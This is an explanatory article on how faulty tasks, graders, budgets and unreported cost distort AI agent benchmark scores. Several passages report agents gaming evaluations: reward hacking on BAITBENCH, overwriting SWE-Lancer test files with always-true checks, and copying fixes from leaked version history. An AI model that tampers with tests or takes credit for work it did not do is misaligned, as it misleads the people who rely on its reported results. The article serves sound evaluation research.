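# How flawed benchmarks overestimate and underestimate AI agents

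## How an agent benchmark produces a score, and how the score can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, so it can take many steps towards a goal, such as opening a file, running a command, checking the result and trying again. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for deciding which ones an agent has solved. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Developers publish scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare products, and forecasters plot them against release dates to estimate how fast capability is growing. OpenAI also uses such results to inform its decisions about safety and deployment, according to its July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

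Benchmark scores are less reliable than these uses require. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) showed that unreported cost and missing comparisons had misled the field about what made agents better. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) measured the errors caused by faulty tasks and grading.

### From instruction to score

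In an invented example, a customer of an online bookshop has moved house and wants order 1042 sent to 12 High Street. The benchmark gives the agent this request as its instruction, along with an environment that contains a copy of the shop's database, tools for looking up and editing orders, and a page of shop rules. Real benchmarks follow the same pattern. Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as consisting of an instruction, a sealed-off software environment, a suite of tests and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. SWE-bench Verified draws on real bug reports from open-source projects. The research group Epoch AI explains that the model receives the report and the code as it stood before the bug was fixed.

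A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the code around the model that turns this text into actions and feeds the results back. It also gives the model tools, memory, retries and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, so the score reflects both.

A benchmark also needs a budget of steps, time or money. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developers of SWE-Agent, an early scaffold for software repair, capped each run at $4. Budgets have since grown, and *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) allows between 4 and 18 hours for each of its 26 engineering tasks. The budget can change which model leads. At an eighth of the full time or less, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 percentage points, but at the full limit Fable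 leads by about 10. A limit can affect scores even when runs don't reach it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher when the researchers told it that it had eight hours to design an aircraft instead of four, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four.

When the agent stops, it leaves the environment in a final state, which in the bookshop is the state of the database. The agent may say it has changed the address, but it has succeeded only if order 1042 now has the new one. The grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, inspects the result and returns a verdict, typically solved or not solved. The score is the average of these verdicts over all tasks, usually with equal weights.

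An agent's score depends partly on chance, because a model's output varies from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the score moved by up to 6 points depending on which run was picked. If a second language model plays the bookshop's customer, its behavior also affects the score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports an experiment in which swapping the simulated customer moved agents' success rates by up to 9 points. Averaging repeated runs reduces the chance variation but doesn't correct for an unrealistic customer, which is present in every run.

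### Kinds of grader

A multiple-choice test needs hardly any of this. The model picks a letter and a program compares it with a key. The key may contain mistakes, but the test has no software environment that can break, and the rate of lucky guesses is known in advance (25% with four options). Zhu and colleagues argue that agent tasks are harder to mark because they need a complicated set-up and their results have no fixed form (a key cannot list every correct program, for example).

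Four kinds of grader do most of the work:

- Unit tests are short programs that run the agent's code and check its behaviour. SWE-bench Verified uses two sets, one of tests that failed before the repair and must now pass, and one of tests that passed before and must still pass.
- Text matching compares the agent's answer with a stored one, either as a whole or by looking for the stored words somewhere inside the answer.
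- State comparison sets the final database or file system against the expected one.
- A model as judge reads the agent's work and gives a verdict. It copes with open-ended answers, but its verdicts can change between readings, and Anthropic advises calibrating them closely against human experts.

All four can cause both false passes and false fails. A false pass is a task that the benchmark counts as solved although the agent did not solve it. A false fail is a task that the benchmark counts as failed although the agent solved it or a flaw made it impossible to solve. Most of the cases in this table come from the checks Zhu and colleagues recommend.

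| Grader | How a false pass can arise | How a false fail can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The tests skip part of the requested behaviour | The tests insist on a detail that the instruction never mentions |
| Text matching | The agent lists every possible answer | The agent words the right answer differently |
| State comparison | A trivial change, or none, produces the expected state | Several final states would be correct and the grader allows one |
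| Model as judge | The judge accepts an empty reply | The judge misreads a valid but unusual solution |

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues trace such errors to benchmarks that violate one or both of two conditions. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity means the grader returns "solved" if and only if the agent solved the task.

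Suppose order 1042 has already left the warehouse, and the shop's rules forbid changes after dispatch. A competent agent looks up the order, reads the rule and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. A do-nothing agent, a test agent that takes no action at all, also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes even though it can't read an order or a rule. The grader compared the two states correctly, so the fault lies in task validity. Poor task validity can also make scores too low. If the tool for editing addresses crashes on every call, no agent can succeed, and those that could otherwise have done the task get a false fail.

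A benchmark has a problem with outcome validity when the task is sound but the grader gives the wrong verdict. If the grader checks only order 1042, it will pass an agent that carelessly writes the new address into every order in the shop. If it accepts only the exact text "12 High Street", it will fail an agent that enters "12 High St", even though the parcel would arrive.

Simple errors do occur in serious benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Anthropic reports that the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after repairs to the benchmark, but Anthropic had also switched to a less restrictive scaffold, so the repairs do not account for all of the 53-point increase.

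False fails are easy to mistake for difficulty. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) warns that a low pass rate can also come from a vague instruction, a broken reference solution or an unreliable environment. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a leading model fails it in all 100 of 100 attempts.

The net error in a benchmark's score depends on how its false passes and false fails balance, so a count of broken tasks doesn't measure it. Overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions tend to produce false fails, while tests that check too little produce false passes. In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, were broken. If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, but the best had reached 80.3%, so models must be passing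 some of them.

### The arithmetic of a flawed score

That balance follows a simple formula. Let p be the true success rate: the share of tasks that the agent solves, or would solve if no flaw stood in its way. Let a be the false-pass rate among unsolved tasks and b the false-fail rate among solved ones. The reported score s is then

s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

where p(1 − b) is the share of tasks that the agent solved and the grader passed, and (1 − p)a is the share that it passed in error. Epidemiologists use the same relation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models as judges. It holds for any grader that returns a yes or a no.

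Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and its grader passes 10% of the tasks an agent fails to solve (a = 10%) and fails 5% of the tasks it does solve (b = 5%). An agent with a true success rate of 40% gets 38 correct passes and 6 false ones, so it scores 44%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% gets 76 correct passes and 2 false ones, so it scores 78%.

| True success rate | Reported score | Error in points | Share of passes that are false |
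|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | +10 | 100% |
| 40% | 44% | +4 | 14% |
| 67% | 67% | 0 | 5% |
| 80% | 78% | −2 | 3% |
| 100% | 95% | −5 | 0% |

The benchmark overestimates weak agents and underestimates strong ones. The two errors cancel when p = a/(a + b), here about 67%. The benchmark also shrinks the gaps between agents. The formula rearranges to s = a + (1 − a − b)p, so each point of true difference changes the score by only 0.85 points, and two agents that are really 40 points apart score 34 points apart.

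Anyone who knows a and b can recover the true rate by solving the formula for p, which gives p = (s − a)/(1 − a − b). In practice a and b are estimates from a small hand-checked sample, and the division magnifies their errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites work showing that the variance of the corrected figure grows with the inverse square of the divisor, 1 − a − b, which measures the grader's quality. With a = 30% and b = 20% the divisor is 0.5, so the corrected figure has twice the standard error of the raw score, not counting the uncertainty in a and b. If the grader is poor, the correction can make the estimate worse.

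The two rates are also easy to confuse with other percentages. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), open-source maintainers reviewed code by AI agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. After an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency, roughly half of it would not have been accepted. That is a share of the passes, whereas *a* is a share of the unsolved tasks. In the table above, *a* stays at 10% while the share of passes that are false falls from 100% to zero. The maintainers also rejected code for poor style, so fixing the bug was not enough to meet their standard.

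The values of a and b can also differ between agents. An agent that looks for loopholes in the grader will have a higher a than one that does not, and it can then rank above a better agent.

### How far a score could be off, and how far it is

SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs by overwriting its test files with a check that is always true. That figure is the highest score an exploit could produce, and it does not show that any published SWE-Lancer score is inflated. For KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics processors, they re-examined programs that an AI system had written and found that the rate of correct ones was overstated by 31 points. Reports of benchmark flaws often put both kinds of figure side by side, but only the second kind measures the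 error in a real result.

How much an exploitable grader actually inflates scores depends on how often agents exploit it to get credit for tasks they haven't done, which is called reward hacking. Measured rates vary widely. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in synthetic machine-learning tasks, 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents involved reward hacking, and prompts that stressed valid work lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. Cole and colleagues found attempts in just 1.3% of 2,912 runs. Eight of those attempts earned any credit, and removing it lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and left the rankings unchanged.

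These results are compatible because the designers of BAITBENCH deliberately put the bait within reach, while Cole and colleagues kept the grader apart from the agent's workspace and had agents try to cheat on each task before accepting it. A low rate can also result from repairs to a benchmark. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes ways to cheat on all four of the agent benchmarks it uses, by finding solutions in the code's version history or on the web. The developers removed the leaked history and then found no significant reward hacking in their own runs. This finding is much more reassuring about their scores than about scores from the unrepaired versions.

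An error in a benchmark score can be measured in percentage points or relative to the true score, and the two are easy to confuse. Reporting 44% when the true score is 40% is an error of 4 points, or 10% in relative terms. Reporting 4% instead of 2% is a smaller error in points, at 2, but a larger relative one, at 100%. Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that their checklist reduced overestimation on a cybersecurity benchmark by 33%, which readers could take to mean a third, but in the body of the paper they specify 33 points. METR also gives its result in two forms, as "roughly half" of the passing code and as a gap of about 24 points between the grader's scores and the maintainers'.

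### Correct scores, mistaken conclusions

Even with a perfect grader, for which a and b are zero, the score can mislead. Suppose a developer adds an elaborate planning routine to a model and the success rate rises by 5 points, but the routine also calls the model ten times as often. If retrying the model without the routine after each failed test would have raised the rate just as much, it would be a mistake to credit the planning for the gain, even though the grader judged every answer correctly. Kapoor and colleagues found this mistake in research on coding agents.

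An agent can also get credit for skill by reproducing a repair from its model's training data, a problem known as contamination. The code works and rightly passes the tests, but the agent has not shown that it can repair a bug it has never seen. Strictly speaking, this is a failure of task validity, and a better grader would not reveal it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination as one reason for the company's change of course.

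A correct verdict also leaves out what the attempt cost. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scores 44.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 41.2%, but Cole and colleagues report that each attempt costs about $235 with Astra and $52 with Sol.

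## What unreported cost and missing baselines do to agent comparisons

An agent can score higher because it is better designed or because it uses more computation. In April 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tested which explained the results of leading coding agents. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers have since made similar comparisons with newer models and mostly found similar results.

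### The HumanEval experiment

HumanEval has 164 short programming problems. Their descriptions include example tests that an agent may run, and a separate set of tests determines whether the final program is correct. Kapoor and colleagues studied three published agents that use the example tests to find and fix mistakes. In LDB, one model writes the program, and the same model or a second one debugs it. Reflexion has the model reflect on why its program failed before it tries again, and LATS searches through different versions of the program.

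The researchers compared these agents with a single call to GPT-4 and with three simple baselines:

- Retry gives the model the same problem again if its program fails an example test. It stops at the first program that passes them all, or after five attempts. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, stays at zero, but even then the output varies a little.
- Warming works the same way but raises the temperature, from zero on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two, so that later attempts differ more from the first.
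- Escalation starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B. If the program fails, it passes the problem to GPT-3.5, then to Llama-3 70B and finally to GPT-4.

None of the baselines plans ahead or works out what went wrong. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Agent | Accuracy (lowest to highest run) | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
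| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| LDB, GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as debugger | 91.0% (89.0–92.1) | $2.19 |
| GPT-4, single call | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |

Warming matched the best agent for less than 40% of the price. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored 5 points lower. LATS and Reflexion had lower average scores than a single call to GPT-4, although the ranges overlap.

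A weak baseline made LDB look better than it was. Its developers reported that plain GPT-4 scored 75.0% and that debugging with GPT-3.5 raised this to 89.6%, a gain of 14.6 points. When Kapoor and colleagues reran both, plain GPT-4 scored 89.6%, and debugging added only 1.4 points.

Repeated attempts raise accuracy because a model that fails once may succeed on another try, and the example tests help identify a correct program. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 30%, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that misreads a problem will often misread it again. On HumanEval, warming gained only 3.6 points over a single call. It added only 27% to the cost because it repeats only the problems that fail.

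On harder problems the effect can be much larger. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million. If nobody measures the cost, developers can therefore raise a score by adding retries, without any new idea.

The researchers plotted accuracy against cost and drew the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both. Reflexion is not on it, because warming is cheaper and more accurate. LDB with GPT-4 is 0.1 points more accurate than warming, far less than the spread between its own runs. Plain GPT-4 is not on the frontier either, because users could solve more problems for the same $1.93 by mixing agents. Sending a random 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would solve about 91.2% of them.

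HumanEval was more likely to be in the training data of newer versions of GPT-4, so the researchers repeated the experiment with versions from June 2023. Warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, LDB with GPT-4 scored 91.2% for $9.31, and LATS scored 83.5% for $360.02.

The experiment undermined the evidence that planning, reflection and debugging had improved coding agents, but it did not show that these techniques are useless. A single call to GPT-4 failed only about 17 of the 164 problems, so a better design could raise the score only slightly. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether the techniques help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

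### Simple and complex scaffolds since 2024

Some developers of web agents add modules that save workflows, lessons or reusable code from earlier tasks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compared three such systems with a plain agent on 655 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of real websites. Because the modules use tokens, the units of text that models process and users pay for, the researchers let the plain agent take 15 steps per task instead of 10. The plain agent had the highest average success rate with all three models tested. With Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 44.8% of tasks using about 74,000 tokens each, while the best agent with an added module solved 41.0% using about 107,000. The plain agent also received tidier page text, with duplicates removed, so the extra steps may not explain its whole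 lead.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested coding agents by running seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. The simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for editing and searching files, long instructions and automatic shortening of the conversation history. Liu and Han also reran the same scaffold with nothing changed, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun, while switching models changed 26%. On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

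The scaffold did matter for some models. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it does not prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task, compared with 1.36 for OpenCode, and had no detectable gain in accuracy.

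*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) comes closest to answering the question that Kapoor and colleagues left open. It tested four models on two benchmarks of long coding tasks. Planning raised the success rate of weaker models but also increased their cost. With stronger models, it mainly lowered cost by reducing repeated checks, and success rates fell slightly. Planning can therefore help on hard tasks, but a gain measured with one model may disappear with a stronger one.

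Teams of agents raise the same problem, because several models working on a task use more computing than one. *PACE* (2026) pools 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the baseline sampled answers repeatedly or had a budget matched to the team's. In 352 of them (74%), the team was no more accurate than the baseline. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team used two to three times as much computing as a single agent but only tied with it, at 73.9%. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) attributes many reported advantages of teams to uncounted computing, but predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context.

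Some evidence favors teams of agents. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), debate between models beat a majority vote over repeated answers by 1.3 points with similar compute, and a method that combines answers from several models beat the majority vote by 2.7 points. Having a model revise its own answer lowered accuracy and used more compute. The test was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, so these results may not carry over to agents that act in an environment.

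### Rankings that mislead users

Kapoor and colleagues also found benchmarks whose rankings would mislead someone choosing an agent for real work. The top agent on WebArena at the time, STeP, solved 35.8% of tasks, over 10 percentage points more than the next best agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for particular WebArena tasks. For example, to open a user's profile on WebArena's copy of Reddit, STeP adds "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. This would stop working if the site changed its addresses. The approach was reasonable for the developers' goal of handling tasks known in advance, but the score is weak evidence of how STeP would perform on unfamiliar websites.

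A held-out test set, with tasks that developers cannot see, guards against this kind of fitting. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out tasks must differ from the public ones. A benchmark for booking flights should hold out changed versions of the booking site, while one for general web use should hold out entirely different tasks. Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks they surveyed had an adequate held-out set or a plan to add one. Those 5 included only one of the 8 benchmarks meant to cover a whole domain, such as web use.

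NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, understates how much money retrieval can save. The researchers compared a model that reads the whole book with one that retrieves a few relevant passages for each question. Accuracy was almost identical, at 67.8% and 67.9%. Reading whole books cost $99.80 and retrieval cost $52.80, a ratio of about 2. The gap was this small because the benchmark asks all its questions about a novel at once, so the model reads each book only once. Readers usually ask one question at a time. For a single question about a new novel, the researchers calculated a cost of $1.12 for reading the book and $0.05 for retrieval, a ratio of about 22.

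Benchmarks can also make agents look less useful than they are, because most benchmarks allow no human help. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. However, tests that include human help are expensive, and their results depend on the helper's skill.

### Reporting cost

Prices change and differ between providers, which complicates ranking agents by cost. Kapoor and colleagues accept that dollar costs are a poor basis for scientific comparisons of models, but argue that buyers need dollar figures. They propose also publishing the number of input and output tokens, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. Technical measures used in place of price can mislead. Mistral, a French AI company, compared models by the number of parameters they use for each token, which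 made its Mixtral 8x7B look about as cheap as Llama 2 13B, although one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) put this advice into practice in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). For the leaderboard's launch, they ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web use, science and customer service. Shared software recorded tokens and dollars across 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 in total. The most expensive model was on the Pareto frontier for accuracy and cost on only one benchmark, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven. On a web benchmark, two agents differed by 2 points in accuracy, although one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. These agents used different models and scaffolds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

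HAL's results also show why token counts are useful. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one benchmark when the researchers measured cost in dollars, and for three when they counted tokens instead. Dollar costs also shift when prices change, and the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

In 21 of 36 HAL comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Some of these results may be due to chance, because HAL mostly ran each combination of model and scaffold once. Repeating runs is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of a HAL run on just 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified at $163, and the highest at $1,600. Newer models also differ widely in how much they gain from more reasoning. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), moving from the low to the high setting raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 23.6 points, while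 GPT-5.4's scores at three settings stayed within 3.7 points of each other.

Cost reporting is still far from standard. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) found that none of eight well-known agent benchmark papers gave the cost of running the agents in tokens, dollars or time. The audit was a pilot with a single auditor. It covered papers that introduced benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and WebArena, and several of these papers came out before Kapoor and colleagues made their recommendations, so it does not show whether developers of newer agents have followed that advice.

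### Errors in the leaderboard's own software

Publishing cost and accuracy together helps only if both are right. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found errors in HAL's figures for both. One error concerned TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL's general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than a scaffold written for the benchmark, across nine models and the 41 tasks that involve the database.

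The benchmark grades a conversation only after it has formally ended. The general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and quit without formally ending the conversation, and HAL's software recorded the ungraded conversation as a failure. Only 51% of this scaffold's conversations were graded, compared with 98% for its rival. When Liu graded the rest from the saved logs, the scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap with its rival. Most of the new passes came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, and the rival scaffold also benefits from this leniency. On tasks that require a change, the rate rose from 28% to 33%.

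The cost column had a different fault. HAL's software counted some model calls twice because they pass through two layers of code and it logged them at each layer. Reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of the 134 runs Liu checked and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because only some runs were doubled, the error can change which agents are on the Pareto frontier, although large cost differences remain. If the software had double-counted only the more expensive of the two web runs above, the real cost ratio would be about 4.6 instead of 9.

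HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the site, but the published numbers had not changed by November 3, 2026. Correctly fixing a benchmark can also reorder its leaderboard. When the developers fixed the grading of banking tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth on the same saved conversations. Liu notes that none of the errors changes which generation of models is stronger.

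### Budgets that are too small

An agent that runs out of budget is marked as failing even if it would have solved the task with a larger one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect by running leading models with a wide range of token budgets. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%, though AISI does not specify whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. Around 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

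Small token budgets lower agents' scores most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. The budget therefore has a large effect on estimates of the longest tasks that agents can handle. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, cybersecurity tasks that take people about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was about 14 hours.

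A larger budget does not help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code. But even in cybersecurity, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget brought one model only negligible gains on the benchmark Cybench.

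*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting results as a curve of score against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the agent may have reached its limit or the test may have kept it from using the extra budget well. Agents can also stop too early. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent 5 million tokens to build an efficient way of processing a large workload, and 39 of 60 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete. One of these agents delivered 49 answers for a workload of millions, with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

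## What faulty tasks and graders do to scores

Publishing an agent's costs and the scores of simple baselines doesn't help if the tasks or the grader are faulty. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions for finding such faults, and measured how much some of these faults distort scores.

### How the checklist works

The researchers started from 78 benchmarks that eight AI companies had cited when releasing models between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. They selected 17 agent benchmarks from these. They combined the known faults of these 17 benchmarks with advice from software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks.

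The checklist has three parts:

- Task validity has ten items on tools, environment and set-up. They ask, for example, whether leftovers from one task can affect the next and whether agents can reach the answers.
- Outcome validity has different items for each kind of grader, aimed at errors like those described earlier.
- Reporting has 13 items, such as whether the developers estimate the effect of known flaws, give confidence intervals and publish the score of a trivial agent.

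A benchmark earns one point for each item it satisfies, and its mark for each part is the average over the items that apply. The researchers assessed ten of the benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. Only Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, got full marks for both kinds of validity. Only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, had developers who reported a trivial agent's score, although this is one of the easiest checks.

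A benchmark that misses a single item, however minor, is marked as failing. MLE-bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions, failed on task validity only because its instructions did not give the versions of Python and other tools. The number of items a benchmark satisfies is also a poor guide to the size of its scoring errors. SWE-Lancer satisfied eight of the ten task-validity items, although an agent could score 100% on it without doing any of the work. GAIA satisfied six, and the researchers measured no scoring error in it.

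### The measured errors

The table shows the errors that Zhu and colleagues measured. A plus sign means that the score was too high.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Error in points | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Leaving the database unchanged passes tasks in which the agent should refuse a request | +38 | Do-nothing agent |
| τ-bench, retail | The same | +6 | Do-nothing agent |
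| SWE-Lancer | Agents can alter the tests | +100 | Possible exploit |
| WebArena | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and a model judge accepts some empty or wrong replies | +1.4 to +5.2 | Estimated effect on agents' scores |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | +31 | Programs written by an AI system |
| OSWorld, Chrome section | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | −28 | UI-TARS, an open-source agent |
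| CVE-Bench | The grader took a command in a log as proof of a successful attack | +32.5 | Agents before and after the repair |
| CVE-Bench | Agents could contact a server directly that they should have reached only through an attack | +10 | Agents before and after the repair |

On τ-bench, an agent that replies with the entire database scores 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. It does slightly better than an agent that does nothing, because its reply contains the few answers the grader checks for.

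One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the model judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53.

Some KernelBench tests could hardly detect a wrong program. One task asks for the average of a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. That average depends only on the length of the list, so testing with random numbers reveals little about whether the program is correct.

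CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right, so a delay confirms the guess. The original grader only checked whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, which can happen without the command running. Researchers found a second flaw because agents passed one type of attack suspiciously often in trial runs.

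### What "up to 100%" means

Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that such flaws can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. This is true of their test agents, such as a do-nothing agent that scores 38% when it should score 0%, so its entire score is error. But we can infer little from this about the published scores of agents that try to do the tasks.

τ-bench shows the difference. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the do-nothing agent. Its score cannot be 38 points too high, because it had only 35 points to lose. It must also have failed some of the tasks that the do-nothing agent passed, for example by changing a booking it should have left alone. Whenever it looked up the booking, read the rules and correctly refused, it earned its pass. The error in its score therefore lies somewhere between 0 and 35 points, and the do-nothing test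 cannot narrow that down.

The OSWorld figure is also an upper limit. The 13 broken tasks make up 28% of the Chrome section, so the section score is 28 points too low only if UI-TARS would have solved all 13 if they had worked. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so these 13 can lower the full score by at most 3.5 points.

The KernelBench and CVE-Bench figures are stronger evidence of large errors because they come from checking what AI systems produced. The KernelBench error is 31 points, and the larger of the two CVE-Bench errors is 32.5 points.

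### Weak tests in SWE-bench

A fault that affects many tasks in a well-known benchmark can still have a small effect on scores. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench. They ran these tests on the human reference repairs and on AI agents' repairs that had passed the original tests. If an agent's repair and the reference behaved differently, two reviewers decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

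They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of SWE-bench. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test removed values from the same rows of both inputs, so it accepted a fix that crashed when only one input had gaps.

The researchers also found that the program that reads the test logs had recorded some tests incorrectly in 54% of Verified tasks, but this had let only 79 wrong repairs pass. Fixing both problems changed 169 repairs on Verified from pass to fail. Across 45 agents with 500 tasks each, that lowered scores by less than 1 point on average. On Lite, the largest drop for any agent was 2.7 points.

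Such small corrections can still change rankings, because leading agents are often close together. Amazon's agent led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of one called devlo with 54.2%, but after the correction both had 53.6%. In all, 11 of 45 ranks changed on Verified and 18 of 44 on Lite. (Zhu and colleagues cite these results but swap the two benchmarks' shares of changed ranks in an appendix.)

The method checks only for false passes, and only on tasks that at least one agent had passed, so it doesn't show whether SWE-bench scores were too high overall.

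### Which way to correct a score

It can be hard to tell even whether a flawed benchmark's scores are too high or too low, as BIRD shows. In this benchmark, an agent turns a question into a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. The grader compares the query's result with that of a reference query written by a person. As an example of good reporting, Zhu and colleagues corrected the leaderboard using an estimate that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. The correction lowered the top score from 74.9% to about 69%.

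Other assumptions about the same error rate would raise the score. In the table, s is the reported score, e is the error rate of 11.65%, and p is the estimated true success rate.

| Assumption | Formula | Estimate for a reported 74.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 11.65% of passes and 11.65% of fails are wrong | p = e + (1 − 2e)s | 69% |
| The grader misjudges 11.65% of solved tasks and 11.65% of unsolved ones | p = (s − e)/(1 − 2e) | 82% |
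| The grader fails 11.65% of solved tasks and never passes an unsolved one | p = s/(1 − e) | 85% |

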